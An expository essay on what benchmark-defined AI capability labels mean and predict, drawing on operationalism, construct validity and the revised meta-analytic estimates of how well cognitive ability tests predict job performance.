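# Capability labels defined by benchmarks: what they mean and what they predict

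## What a test-defined term means and what makes it significant

People who build, sell, study or regulate AI systems often describe them by their test results. They may say that one system "reasons at expert level" because it reached a set score on a set of hard exam questions, or that another has "a one-hour time horizon" because it completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. These descriptions are capability labels, which people apply to a system because of its result on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. The label has a precise meaning because the benchmark defines it, but it is significant only if knowing it helps someone predict something else about the system. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1920s about whether terms defined by tests are significant in this way. They wrote mostly about physics and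 psychology, but their distinctions apply to AI with little change.

A term can have a clear meaning and still be unimportant. The philosopher Carl Hempel illustrated this with an invented quantity, "hage", which is a person's height in millimetres multiplied by their age in years. Someone 1,700 mm tall and 40 years old has a hage of 68,000, and so does someone 2,000 mm tall and 34 years old. Anyone who knows a person's height and age can calculate their hage, and two people who do so will agree. But hage appears in no known law, and nobody has found anything else that people of equal hage have in common.

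### Bridgman's operational definitions

Hage would nonetheless have met the standard that the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman proposed for scientific terms in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). Bridgman held that a concept "is synonymous with a corresponding set of operations". On this view, we know what length means if we can tell the length of any object, and a physicist needs nothing more. An operational definition specifies when a term applies by naming a procedure and the result it must give. Michigan Tech's *Operationism*, a set of lecture notes on Hempel, gives the example that a substance is an acid if blue litmus paper turns red in it.

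*Operationalism* (2009), Hasok Chang's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces Bridgman's interest in this to his laboratory work and to Einstein. In his laboratory, Bridgman created pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had reached before, and every existing gauge broke down. He had to devise new gauges to measure what he had achieved, and then more as he broke his own records. Einstein's influence came from his work on simultaneity. Physicists had assumed that "at the same time" meant the same thing for two events in one place and for two events far apart. Einstein saw that the distant case needed its own procedure, and he proposed sending a light beam from each event to the midpoint between them and seeing whether the beams arrive together. Bridgman thought physicists could have noticed this need without Einstein if they had asked how anyone would check that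 distant events were simultaneous.

Bridgman's main example was length. An experimenter measures a house lot by laying a rod along it, marking where the far end falls, moving the rod up to the mark, and counting how many times this takes. The experimenter must also watch the rod's temperature and make sure the rod is not a magnet. A physicist can measure a slow street car the same way by climbing aboard with the rod, but nobody can board a star or a cathode particle, so fast bodies need another procedure. Einstein gave one, and Bridgman concluded that Einstein's "length" does not mean the same thing as the rod user's. The distance to the moon comes from the travel time of light, and the distance to a far star from longer chains of reasoning. For Bridgman, different sets of operations define different concepts, and strictly each should have its own name.

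He allowed scientists to keep a single name where the two procedures give the same numbers, within experimental error, in every case where both are possible. He considered this a convenience, not proof that the procedures measure the same thing. He saw a risk that a word would still sound meaningful where its procedure could no longer be carried out, and later wrote that "our verbal machinery has no built-in cutoff."

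If testers strictly followed the rule that each test procedure defines its own capability, they would need many more labels. For example, a system may take the same benchmark with or without a search tool, and with one attempt at each question or ten. These options make four procedures, which would define four capabilities, each with its own name.

Psychologists took up the idea more eagerly than physicists did, and their use of it is closer to the AI case because they too wanted to measure things that can't be measured directly. In 1935 the Harvard psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens argued that every psychological concept needs a definition in terms of public, repeatable operations. *Psychological operationisms at Harvard* (Verhaegh) cites a later recollection that within a few years virtually everyone in the field was an operationist of some kind. Edward Tolman, who studied rats, treated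 hunger as time since the last feeding. Undergraduates learn a looser version. *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* (Green, 1992) gives the example of a researcher who has no direct measure of anger, so measures loudness of voice or blood pressure and takes that as the operational definition.

A dispute over Fechner's law shows how the strict version was useful. The law, from the study of perception, is γ = k log(β/b), where β is the size of a stimulus, b is the threshold value and k is a constant. Psychologists commonly read γ as the intensity of the sensation. H. M. Johnson objected in 1930, as Verhaegh recounts, that γ is only the result of the procedures for finding k, b and β. He argued that anyone who wants to call it the intensity of the sensation must name a separate procedure for measuring that intensity, then check that the two agree. The same objection applies to reading a benchmark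 score as a measure of "reasoning".

### Meaning and significance

Hempel agreed that scientific terms need a connection to observation, which he called empirical import. Hage has plenty of it but lacks systematic import, a place in the laws and theories by which scientists explain and predict. Hempel pictured concepts as knots and laws as the threads between them, a web that psychologists later called a nomological network. The philosopher Gustav Bergmann, who took part with Hempel and Bridgman in a 1953 symposium on operationalism, drew a similar distinction. For him, a definition gives a concept its meaning, and the laws in which the concept occurs give it significance. Significance in this sense is unrelated to statistical significance.

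Specific gravity, by contrast, is a defined quantity that does appear in a general law. Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, starts from the rough generalisation that wood floats on water and iron sinks in it. This covers only two materials and one liquid, and it has exceptions, since some heavy woods sink and a hollow iron sphere can float. If a body's specific gravity is defined as its weight divided by its volume, the generalisation can be replaced by the statement that a solid body floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is less than the liquid's. This statement covers every solid and every liquid, without the earlier exceptions.

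Specific gravity and hage each combine two easy measurements in one step, and their definitions alone don't show which is worth having. Finding out requires experiments, such as putting objects in water. Even a carefully worded definition can't establish in advance that a term is significant, because that is a discovery about the world.

Hempel also counted statistical laws. In his example, a child catches measles after exposure, and the relevant generalisation gives only a high probability of infection. This matters for capability labels because no one expects a benchmark score to determine exactly how a system will do at work. A dependable probability would be enough. The variable also doesn't have to belong to an established theory. B. F. Skinner recorded how much food hungry rats ate over two hours and found that the amount followed N = Ktⁿ, where t is the time elapsed and K and n are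 constants. Verhaegh reports that n stayed between 0.67 and 0.71 when Skinner varied the rat, the size of the food and the previous day's feeding. "Amount eaten by time t" is as plain an operational variable as hage, and it followed a regularity that held under these changes.

Hempel and Bergmann differed over whether such discoveries alter what a term means. Bergmann held that a term's definition stays the same whether or not the term later proves significant. Hempel, in his 1966 textbook, thought that fully understanding a scientific term requires knowing the theoretical principles in which it occurs, so a test fixes only part of its meaning. For AI benchmarks, this difference can be narrowed by using "operational meaning" for the part of a label's meaning that its test fixes, and leaving open how much more the label means.

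Capability labels usually suggest more than their test definitions because they borrow ordinary words. People already associate a great deal with "expert" and "reasoning", whereas an invented term like "hage" has no familiar meaning to mislead them. In *What Makes a Concept Good?*, an essay on concepts in the social sciences, Gerring (1999) recalls the old definition of a human being as a featherless biped, which picks out the right animals but misses nearly everything that people mean by "human". Gerring lists eight criteria for a good concept, including theoretical usefulness, and argues that they trade off against each other. When a definition departs from ordinary usage, readers forget it or drift back to the familiar sense. With a capability label, this tends to mean reading the score as evidence for the larger claim.

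### When the test is the definition

Suppose someone applies the 1927 thesis literally and defines "reasons at expert level" as scoring 80% or more on a certain benchmark, and nothing more. The benchmark then measures expert reasoning by definition, and no discovery could show that it doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Donald Gillies argued in 1972 that if a method of measurement fully defines a concept, the method is automatically valid, as a matter of convention or even tautology.

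Defining "expert reasoning" by a test score causes trouble when a model's training data contains test items or their answers, which is called contamination. A system that had memorised the answer key would reason at expert level by definition. A strict operationalist could reply that Bridgman wanted every detail of a procedure spelled out, so the definer can add a clause that excludes contaminated systems. But the test with the clause and the test without it are different procedures, and by Bridgman's own rule they define different concepts. Nothing in either procedure explains why the version with the clause should get the name "expert reasoning". Anyone who prefers that version, as nearly everyone would, already expects expert reasoning to carry over to questions the system has never met. Because that expectation goes beyond the test, it leaves room for the test to fail as a measure of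 expert reasoning.

In 1966, Hempel objected that if every procedure defines its own concept, there are as many temperatures as there are kinds of thermometer, and a single law about how gases expand with heat becomes a separate law for each kind. He thought the result would be unmanageable and, worse, would defeat science's aim of a simple and unified account of nature. Bridgman doubted that nature was so simple, and he thought unity had to be demonstrated rather than assumed. He seems right about the need to demonstrate it. We need data to tell whether two benchmarks for "reasoning" measure the same thing, because a shared name is not evidence that they do.

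Hempel's second objection is harder to answer. Scientists begin with a rough criterion, use it to find laws, and then learn from those laws that the criterion was only approximate, so they amend it. Under strict operationalism, the amended criterion would define a new concept, and nobody could describe it as a better measurement of the old one. The Michigan Tech notes also show that giving one term two tests has an odd logical consequence. If litmus paper and some other procedure both define "acid", the definitions together imply that the two tests always agree, which is a factual claim that experiments could refute.

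Bridgman made concessions on much of this. By 1938 he called his statement that meanings are synonymous with operations "obviously going too far when taken out of context", and explained that to know what he meant by a term, one must know the conditions under which he would use it. He counted calculation and thought as operations. He later said that theoretical physicists were free to explore any construction they liked, as long as the whole system connected to measurement somewhere. At the 1953 symposium he disowned the movement, saying "I have created a Frankenstein". Verhaegh argues that Bridgman had never offered a strict criterion, and points to a warning in the 1927 book that our concepts are too hazy for a clean-cut logical analysis.

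The concessions weakened operationalism as a theory of meaning, and it did not recover. Henry Margenau, a physicist at Yale, pointed out that the doctrine is trivial if "operations" include mental and pencil-and-paper work, and too restrictive if they include only laboratory procedures.

Chang thinks a useful discipline survives for extending a concept to conditions its old measure can't reach. His example is Josiah Wedgwood, the eighteenth-century potter, whose kilns ran so hot that mercury boiled and glass melted. Wedgwood noticed that pieces of clay shrink at such heats and built a temperature scale on the shrinkage, with red heat as zero. Nobody could fault the scale as a measure of what the clay did. But other people wanted to know what his numbers meant in ordinary terms, so he converted them to Fahrenheit using the expansion of silver. The conversion put his air-furnace at 21,877°F.

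With that, Wedgwood had made a claim that could be wrong. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that silver melts very soon after it reaches a bright red heat, as chemists who had ruined silver crucibles knew, whereas Wedgwood's figures put its melting point four and a half times higher than a full red heat. Neither the fuel nor the extra draught of air could account for such a gap. Daniell could make this argument from ordinary experience with fires and crucibles, without a rival thermometer.

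Chang concludes from this that measuring is only one of the things people do with a concept. They also heat, cool and melt things, and these activities give "temperature" a meaning they can use to judge a thermometer. The same reasoning applies to benchmark scores as to Wedgwood's measurements. While a developer reports only that a system scored 80% on a named test, others can dispute only the arithmetic. Once the developer converts the 80% into "expert level", people who work with experts or with the system are entitled to compare that claim with their own experience.

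### What a score adds to what is already known

Hage correlates with other quantities, so it can't be called useless for lack of correlations. The reason it correlates with them leads to a better account of what a useful measure does.

The correlation coefficient r measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. It is their covariance (the average product of their deviations from their means) divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation in one variable that a straight-line forecast from the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation. When one variable is a test score and the other is a separately measured outcome, often a later one, the correlation is the usual measure of the test's predictive validity, which is how well the score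 forecasts the outcome.

Among children between two and twelve, hage (height multiplied by age) would have considerable predictive validity for weight, because children grow taller and heavier as they get older. A researcher who saw only the correlation might conclude that hage was a decent test.

But a child's hage is calculated from height and age, so it adds no information to those two measurements. In a class of children who are all exactly seven, hage is seven times height and ranks the children in the same order as height does. A statistician who predicts weight by adding a term for height and a term for age might get a better fit by including their product, but only because the formula would have a better shape. A score's incremental validity is how much it improves a forecast beyond the variables already known. Hage has no incremental validity over a forecast that makes full use of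 height and age.

Specific gravity also adds nothing for someone who knows a body's weight and volume, but it is a good concept because it keeps everything in those two measurements that matters for whether the body floats. A physicist asking only that question no longer needs the original measurements. Hage, by contrast, loses information that helps predict a child's weight. A child of seven who is 1,200 mm tall and a child of seven and a half who is 1,120 mm tall both have a hage of 8,400, but the taller one will usually be heavier.

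A benchmark score is a new measurement, not a calculation from existing ones, so it can improve a forecast. How much it improves the forecast depends on how much it overlaps with what people already know, which can't be determined from its correlation with the outcome alone. Suppose an existing measure and a new test each correlate 0.6 with some outcome, so that each alone accounts for 36% of its variation. When two measures have the same correlation r with an outcome and correlate s with each other, together they account for 2r²/(1 + s) of its variation. The new test therefore adds about 2 percentage points if s is 0.9, for a total of 38%, and about 19 points if s is 0.3, for a total of 55%.

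Release date can confound benchmark correlations in AI, much as age can in comparisons of children. Newer systems tend to score higher on most benchmarks and to be more useful, so almost any score will correlate with almost any outcome across systems from several years. A more demanding test compares how well the score predicts outcomes with how well release date, training compute and existing benchmark scores predict them. It also helps to compare systems of similar age, because a correlation that is strong across five years of models may be weak among the few a buyer is choosing between this month.

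### Three questions about a capability label

The outcomes that matter most are deployment outcomes, which are what happens outside testing when people use a system for a real purpose. For example, a patient makes the right decision, or a client accepts a piece of work. There are three questions to ask about any capability label, and good evidence on one does not answer the others.

A label is well defined if two teams that follow the published procedure on the same system get nearly the same result. The procedure must therefore specify everything that affects the score, such as the tools allowed, the number of attempts and the treatment of contaminated items. Hage meets this standard very well. Some widely used labels meet it poorly, because their users never agreed on a test or because they changed the test but kept the name.

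A capability label may predict results on other tests. If systems that do well on one set of reasoning problems also do well on different problems by different authors, the score reflects more than the peculiarities of one question set. This is significance in Bergmann's sense, because it links one test-defined variable to others. It is also the easiest kind to find, because the scores already exist. But tests resemble one another. Most pose a complete question with a known answer, and the answers have no practical consequences, so a group of benchmarks could agree closely because they share these features.

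Testing whether the label predicts deployment outcomes requires measuring what happened in use, which takes longer and costs more, and the people using the system also affect the result. The outcome needs an operational definition too. Whether "the client accepted the work" depends on who the client was and how closely they looked, so a weak link between score and outcome may come from a flawed outcome measure. Daniell faced the same difficulty when he could check Wedgwood's clay pyrometer only against crucibles and fuel, and he managed because the discrepancy was so large.

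## Intelligence tests and job performance

Psychologists have compared intelligence test scores with other measures, including performance at work, for about a century. Much of their evidence on work comes from one set of tests, and they have changed their minds about how well its scores predict performance, even though the scores themselves have stayed the same.

The US Army's use of intelligence tests in the First World War gave psychology new credibility and started a public dispute over what the scores mean. According to History Matters, a history teaching site, the commentator Walter Lippmann attacked the army tests in six essays in the New Republic in 1922. The next year the magazine published *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, in which the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test." This became the best-known operational definition in psychology.

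### What Boring claimed

Boring observed that people differ widely in their scores on a given test, that someone who retakes it seldom does much better or worse, and that a different test ranks the same people in roughly the same order. He also noted that children improve until about age fourteen on average, but that each child tends to keep the same rank among children of the same age. He concluded that the tests measure some capacity, and that the only rigorous way to begin discussing it was to define it as the capacity to do well in an intelligence test.

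Boring called this a narrow definition and wished psychologists had chosen a more technical word, because people ordinarily mean much more by "intelligence". He also considered the definition provisional, to be used "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition." His view therefore differs from the strict reading of Bridgman, whose book appeared four years later. Boring's definition identifies something to study, and researchers then have to use correlations with other measures to find out what it is related to.

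Much of the article warns against overinterpreting the scores. Army psychologists had put the average "mental age" of Americans at about fourteen, which people took as a national disgrace. Boring replied that the average American adult was also only as tall as a twenty-year-old, and nobody minded that. The figure meant only that one capacity stops growing in adolescence, while skill and knowledge presumably go on accumulating. Some competent army surgeons had scored low, and he did not doubt their value to the army. He also left open whether people inherit intelligence.

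He sometimes went further than his definition allowed. He compared intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, and concluded that the low-scoring surgeons had simply taken longer to learn their profession. He gave no evidence for this claim about their careers.

### The common factor

Boring attributed the agreement between tests to a "common factor", an idea the British psychologist Charles Spearman had introduced in 1904. People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as arithmetic. Spearman proposed that every test draws on one general ability and on an ability specific to that test.

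Under this proposal, if the special abilities are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their correlations with the common factor. Suppose four tests correlate 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 with that factor. The first two tests should then correlate 0.56 with each other, and the last two 0.30. The product of those two correlations is 0.168, and pairing the tests in either of the other two possible ways should give the same product. Explaining data that depart far from this pattern requires more than one common factor.

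The same arithmetic explains something Boring reported, which is that whole intelligence tests agree with each other better than the short tests inside them do. If every short test correlates 0.7 with the common factor, any two of them correlate only 0.49. But the special abilities largely cancel out in a total. Two batteries made up of ten such tests each, with no test in common, would correlate 0.91. (Boring's own arithmetic was looser. He took a correlation of "60 percent" to mean that a capacity was 60% intelligence, whereas a correlation of 0.6 accounts for only 36% of the variation.)

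Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, pointed out from 1916 that many small abilities could produce the same correlations between tests as a single common ability. If there were a thousand unrelated abilities and each test drew on a random five hundred of them, any two tests would share about 250 and correlate about 0.5, although no single ability would enter into every test. A score on one mental test can therefore be used to predict scores on others without establishing what produces it.

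### Cronbach and Meehl's network

Hempel's objection applies to Boring's definition if it is taken strictly, because nobody could then call a revised test a better measure of the same thing. The editor of the Psychological Review put this problem to six contributors in a 1945 symposium, and Green reports that only three of them answered it. Boring thought testers could show that the new test was equivalent to something else. Bridgman saw a first definition as the start of a "spiral approximation", and the philosopher Herbert Feigl took a similar view.

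Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, two American psychologists, gave a fuller answer in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), written after they served on a committee that drew up standards for published tests. Some uses of a test need no theory of what it measures. An employer may not care whether workers can manipulate blocks, but will use a block test if it predicts something the employer does care about. The problem is harder when testers read a score as a measure of a construct, an attribute such as anxiety or intelligence that nobody observes directly. Cronbach and Meehl called this problem construct validity.

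Their example is a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. As long as the tester reports only this correlation, there is nothing to interpret. Once the tester says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can suggest that it measures academic ambition instead, and more evidence becomes relevant. The test also correlates 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their fraternity brothers and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but barely relates to vocational aims, a pattern that ambition would not explain well.

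Drawing on Hempel, Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the set of laws that connect it to observations and to other constructs. To explain what anxiety is, a psychologist has to state these connections. Two tests that look nothing alike can measure the same construct if the network connects both to it, just as physicists use different methods to measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory.

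Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because its results tended to agree with teachers' judgements, and would have discarded it otherwise. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers called the child stupid, psychologists trusted the test and asked what was distorting the teachers' judgement. By then, the scale's results were connected to enough other evidence to outweigh the teachers' judgements that had first justified its use.

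New findings can also change what testers take a construct to be. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who tries out seven short tests of intellect. Vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities tests correlate with one another, while reaction time and two others don't. The psychologist concludes that intelligence is skill with words. Then a block puzzle with mimed instructions correlates strongly with the factor those four tests share, and the verbal interpretation looks wrong. If a construct gets its meaning from its laws, such a finding changes its meaning as well as its significance, and Bergmann's distinction between the two is hard to maintain.

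The psychologist Harold Bechtoldt replied in 1959 that Cronbach and Meehl had confused a variable's meaning with its significance. He thought investigators should define a variable by the operations used to measure it and treat whatever they later learn about it as its significance. His worry was reasonable, because if each new law changes what "anxiety" means, two psychologists with different theories mean different things by the word and are not disagreeing about anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl had already accepted part of this. They wrote that altering a network to fit a failed prediction is "in effect, redefining the construct", and they required new data before anyone published the altered version.

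They also had a good argument for using constructs. A purely operational tester would list how strongly the test predicts each outcome studied so far, but a counsellor often has to forecast how someone will behave in a situation that is not on the list. To do so, the counsellor has to suppose that the test reflects something general, such as anxiety, and reason from what psychologists know about it.

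### Whether the attribute has to exist

Unlike either side in that exchange, the Dutch psychologist Denny Borsboom requires that something called intelligence exist. In his doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, he recalls a seminar at which a speaker mentioned in passing that an unobserved variable causes test scores. A listener asked whether the speaker really thought mental concepts could be causes, and the speaker fell silent. Borsboom came to think that measurement depends on the answer. On his causal account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.

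Correlations alone can't establish what a test measures. Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, notes that cities with more churches have more murders, because both increase with population. On the causal account of measurement, the number of churches is a rough measure of a city's population, because population causes it. It is not a measure of how violent the city is, even though it predicts the number of murders. Whether intelligence tests measure general intelligence therefore depends on whether Spearman or Thomson was right. If, as Thomson proposed, test scores come from hundreds of small abilities in changing combinations, the tests do not measure general intelligence, but they still predict other things just as well.

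Borsboom also doubts that psychology has the kind of networks Cronbach and Meehl described. Its theories connect loosely defined ideas in vague ways, which Borsboom calls "nomological sketchwork". Schimmack is much more sympathetic to the 1955 article but agrees that few researchers have done what Cronbach and Meehl asked, and concludes that nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are.

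Other theorists focused on the validity of how people use a test rather than of the test itself. Cronbach and Meehl had already written that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, built a general theory on this idea. Messick (1994), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, calls the usual division into content, criterion and construct validity "fragmented and incomplete". He treats validity as a single judgement about how far evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores and the actions based on it. Michael Kane later turned this into a procedure in which the tester writes out each step from the answers to the final decision, then looks for evidence on the weakest steps. The same ability test, scored the same way, might be valid for choosing trainee mechanics but invalid for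 deciding which children need special schooling.

The dispute continues, and Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, reports that no definition of validity has everyone's agreement. But the distinction between meaning and significance still holds for the score itself. The test procedure determines what "scored 120 on this test" means, and no later discovery changes that. As Schimmack points out, an IQ score can predict success in graduate school without anyone making a claim about what it measures. The distinction does not hold for "intelligence" when the word means more than the score, because Cronbach and Meehl were right that people learn what they are talking about partly by finding out what it is related to. Someone who uses a score only to forecast an outcome can avoid the question of what intelligence is, provided that somebody has properly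 measured how accurate the forecast is, which has proved difficult for job performance.

### How 0.28 became 0.51

The US Employment Service developed the General Aptitude Test Battery to match people to jobs. Over several decades it ran more than 700 studies that compared workers' scores with measures of their performance, usually supervisors' ratings. In 1983 the psychologist John Hunter analysed 515 of these studies. For jobs of medium complexity, the average correlation between the general ability score and the ratings was 0.28. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and Hunter published a widely cited summary of research on nineteen hiring methods, in which the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance was 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, trace the difference to two statistical corrections.

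Hunter's first correction dealt with errors in the ratings. Two supervisors who rate the same workers agree only moderately, with a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6. If their disagreement is random error, it makes the observed correlation between test scores and performance too low. Hunter therefore divided the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which he took to be 0.60. This raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.36. A National Academy of Sciences committee that reviewed the battery in 1989 assumed a reliability of 0.80, which gives a smaller increase. A minority of psychologists reject using agreement between raters to estimate reliability. Their objection has some merit, since two supervisors may see different parts of a person's work and both be right.

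The second correction was for range restriction. An employer wants to know how well a test predicts performance among all applicants, but can observe performance only among the people it hired. If it hired people with high scores, their scores vary less than those of all applicants, which lowers the correlation between scores and performance.

The size of the effect follows from two assumptions. Take the people who were hired, and choose units in which their scores and their performance each have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation r is then also the slope of the line that forecasts performance from score. The line accounts for r² of the variance in performance and leaves 1 − r² unexplained. Now let U be the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by that among the people hired. If the same line holds for all applicants, with the same scatter around it, it accounts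 for r²U² of the variance in their performance and again leaves 1 − r². The correlation among all applicants is therefore

R = rU / √(1 − r² + r²U²)

If r is 0.30 and U is 1.5, the top of the fraction is 0.45 and the bottom is 1.055, so R is 0.43. If U is 1, R equals r. Hunter used a U of 1.5, which raises the 0.36 from the first correction to about 0.50, close to the figure that Schmidt and Hunter published.

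### The case for 0.31

The result then depends on whether U really was 1.5. Hunter had no scores for the applicants to these jobs, so he pooled the workers from all the studies and used the spread of their scores. That spread is closer to the spread in the whole national workforce than to the spread among people who apply for one kind of job.

Sackett and colleagues object mainly that the employers had not used the test to select workers. In about 80% of the studies, the Employment Service tested people who already held the job, and in the rest it tested applicants but did not give the employer their scores. Hiring could narrow the range of scores only indirectly, through some other selection method, such as an interview, that correlated with the test.

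Indirect restriction is usually slight. Suppose an employer hires the top half of its applicants. If it ranks them by the test itself, the standard deviation of their test scores falls from 1 to 0.60, so U is 1.67. If it ranks them by a method that correlates 0.5 with the test, the standard deviation falls only to 0.92, so U is 1.09. Sackett and colleagues found no two different kinds of hiring method that correlate much above 0.5. To produce Hunter's figure, nearly every employer would have had to select by something that correlated 0.8 or more with the test and reject almost everyone. A later set of 264 studies of the same battery, which followed similar procedures, gave a U of 1.06, which would raise 0.36 only to 0.38 in the formula.

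They found the same kind of error in other reviews. A European review by Salgado and colleagues raised an observed correlation from 0.29 to 0.62. The reviewers took a U of 1.61 from a minority of the studies and applied it to all of them, although 78% had tested existing employees. They also estimated many of the U values from the share of applicants hired, which assumes that employers chose people by the test alone. At 174 American colleges, which offered places to 62% of applicants on average, this method would give a U of 1.54 for scores on the SAT admissions test, but the actual figure was 1.2.

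Sackett and colleagues did not correct the ability test studies for range restriction, because nobody had recorded the information needed to do so soundly. They reasoned that a small underestimate was better than a large overestimate, and they admitted that they had used the faulty methods themselves and taught them to students. They also included jobs at every level of complexity, which lowered the observed correlation in the early American studies from 0.28 to 0.25. After correction for errors in the ratings, the correlation was 0.32 in those studies and 0.27 in the later American ones. The average of these two figures and those from the European review and a British one, weighted by the number of people, was 0.31.

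Dropping the correction for range restriction accounts for most of the fall from 0.51 to 0.31, taking the figure to 0.36. Most of the remaining drop comes from including all jobs, which changes the question rather than correcting a mistake.

### The replies and the newer data

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, disputed the advice not to correct studies of existing employees. Other critics object that most of the revised figures are uncorrected, and that an average over all jobs hides the stronger relation between test scores and performance in complex jobs. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, argue that the evidence still supports using these tests in hiring and admissions.

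The critics are right that zero is not the best estimate of the restriction, because some of the employers must have selected people partly for ability. When Sackett and colleagues recalculated their own figure with a lower reliability for the ratings and as much indirect restriction as they considered plausible, it rose from 0.31 to 0.36. The same assumptions give about 0.42 for the medium-complexity jobs behind the 1998 figure. Getting back to 0.51 requires strong restriction in studies where employers never saw the scores, and the battery's later studies are evidence against that.

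Newer studies show a still weaker relationship. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), another analysis led by Sackett, covers 153 samples from this century with 40,740 people in total. The average observed correlation was 0.16, or 0.22 after correction. The observed correlation is itself lower than the 0.24 average in the older studies, whereas the drop from 0.51 to 0.31 came mostly from handling old data differently. Jobs, the tests, or the way supervisors rate people may have changed, but an average can't show which.

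On Bechtoldt's account of validity, psychologists in this history learned more about the significance of a variable without changing its definition. Cronbach and Meehl would say that a failed prediction may be the fault of the test, the theory or the study, so a weak correlation with job performance might mean that the tests measure intelligence poorly or that most jobs need less of it than psychologists supposed. Borsboom could reply that none of these figures bears directly on whether the tests measure intelligence. An employer only has to decide how much weight to give the score, and the size of the correlation matters a great deal for that decision.

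### What the difference is worth to an employer

Suppose an employer ranks a large pool of applicants by an ability test and hires the top tenth. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the hires average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Their expected advantage in job performance is that number multiplied by the correlation between test scores and performance. The table gives this advantage in standard deviations of performance, and the approximate chance that one of these hires would do the job better than a random applicant.

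| Estimate | Correlation | Share of variation in performance | Expected advantage | Chance of doing better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter | 0.51 | 26% | 0.90 | 75% |
| Sackett and colleagues | 0.31 | 10% | 0.54 | 65% |
| *A Contemporary Look* | 0.22 | 5% | 0.39 | 61% |

A coin toss would give 50% in the last column, and certainty would be 100%. The test's result is halfway between the two on the 1998 estimate, but less than a quarter of the way up from 50% on the newest one. Even so, an advantage of 0.39 standard deviations could easily repay the cost of a short test for an employer that hires hundreds of people.

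These figures assume that performance is rated without error. The employer's records would show a smaller advantage, because supervisors make errors in their ratings. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.60, a correlation of 0.31 with true performance becomes 0.24 with the ratings, and the expected advantage falls from 0.54 to 0.42. The correlation also varies between workplaces. Sackett and colleagues estimate that it is below 0.13 in about a tenth of them, where the top tenth of scorers would have an advantage of less than 0.23.

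The revision also changed how ability tests compare with the alternatives. Schmidt and Hunter had given ability tests and structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, the same estimate of 0.51. Sackett and colleagues put structured interviews at 0.42 and ability tests at 0.31. The gap between the average scores of Black and white Americans is about 0.79 standard deviations on ability tests and 0.23 in structured interviews. Berry, Lievens and colleagues, in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, describe the conventional view that employers who give ability tests less weight can hire a more diverse workforce, but only by predicting performance much less accurately. The loss of accuracy was large because ability tests were estimated at 0.51. At 0.31, an employer loses much less by relying on the interview.

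## Reasoning benchmarks and general capability scores

People who say that an AI system "reasons" often have little evidence beyond a test score, whereas psychologists who disagreed about intelligence tests had decades of correlations to argue over. When Anthropic announced Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, it used the system's accuracy on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses this announcement as an example of a claim that goes well beyond what its test supports. Claude is a language model, a system that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, so it might answer a chemistry question by working it out or by recalling something close to the answer.

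Most people who read that a model has "graduate-level reasoning" will expect it to do well on other reasoning problems and assume that reasoning is a separate strength from knowing a lot of science. Both expectations are about how scores on different tests relate, so researchers can check them against existing data.

### What benchmark authors define and justify

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how carefully benchmark developers connect their benchmarks to the abilities they name. From 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, they selected the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini removed off-topic papers, leaving 522. Then 29 specialists read those and kept 445, of which 18.5% dealt with reasoning. When two reviewers coded the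 same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure. But the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of all the papers had a widely agreed definition. Just over half (53.4%) gave some justification for treating the benchmark as a measure of its target. About a third compared their results with those of similar benchmarks (35.2%) or with a more realistic setting (31.2%), and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

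Some of the faults are easy to miss. Several benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American school mathematics contest that bans calculators. These questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on them is a poor guide to how well it will handle large, awkward numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a strict format, so a model may lose marks even when its reasoning is sound.

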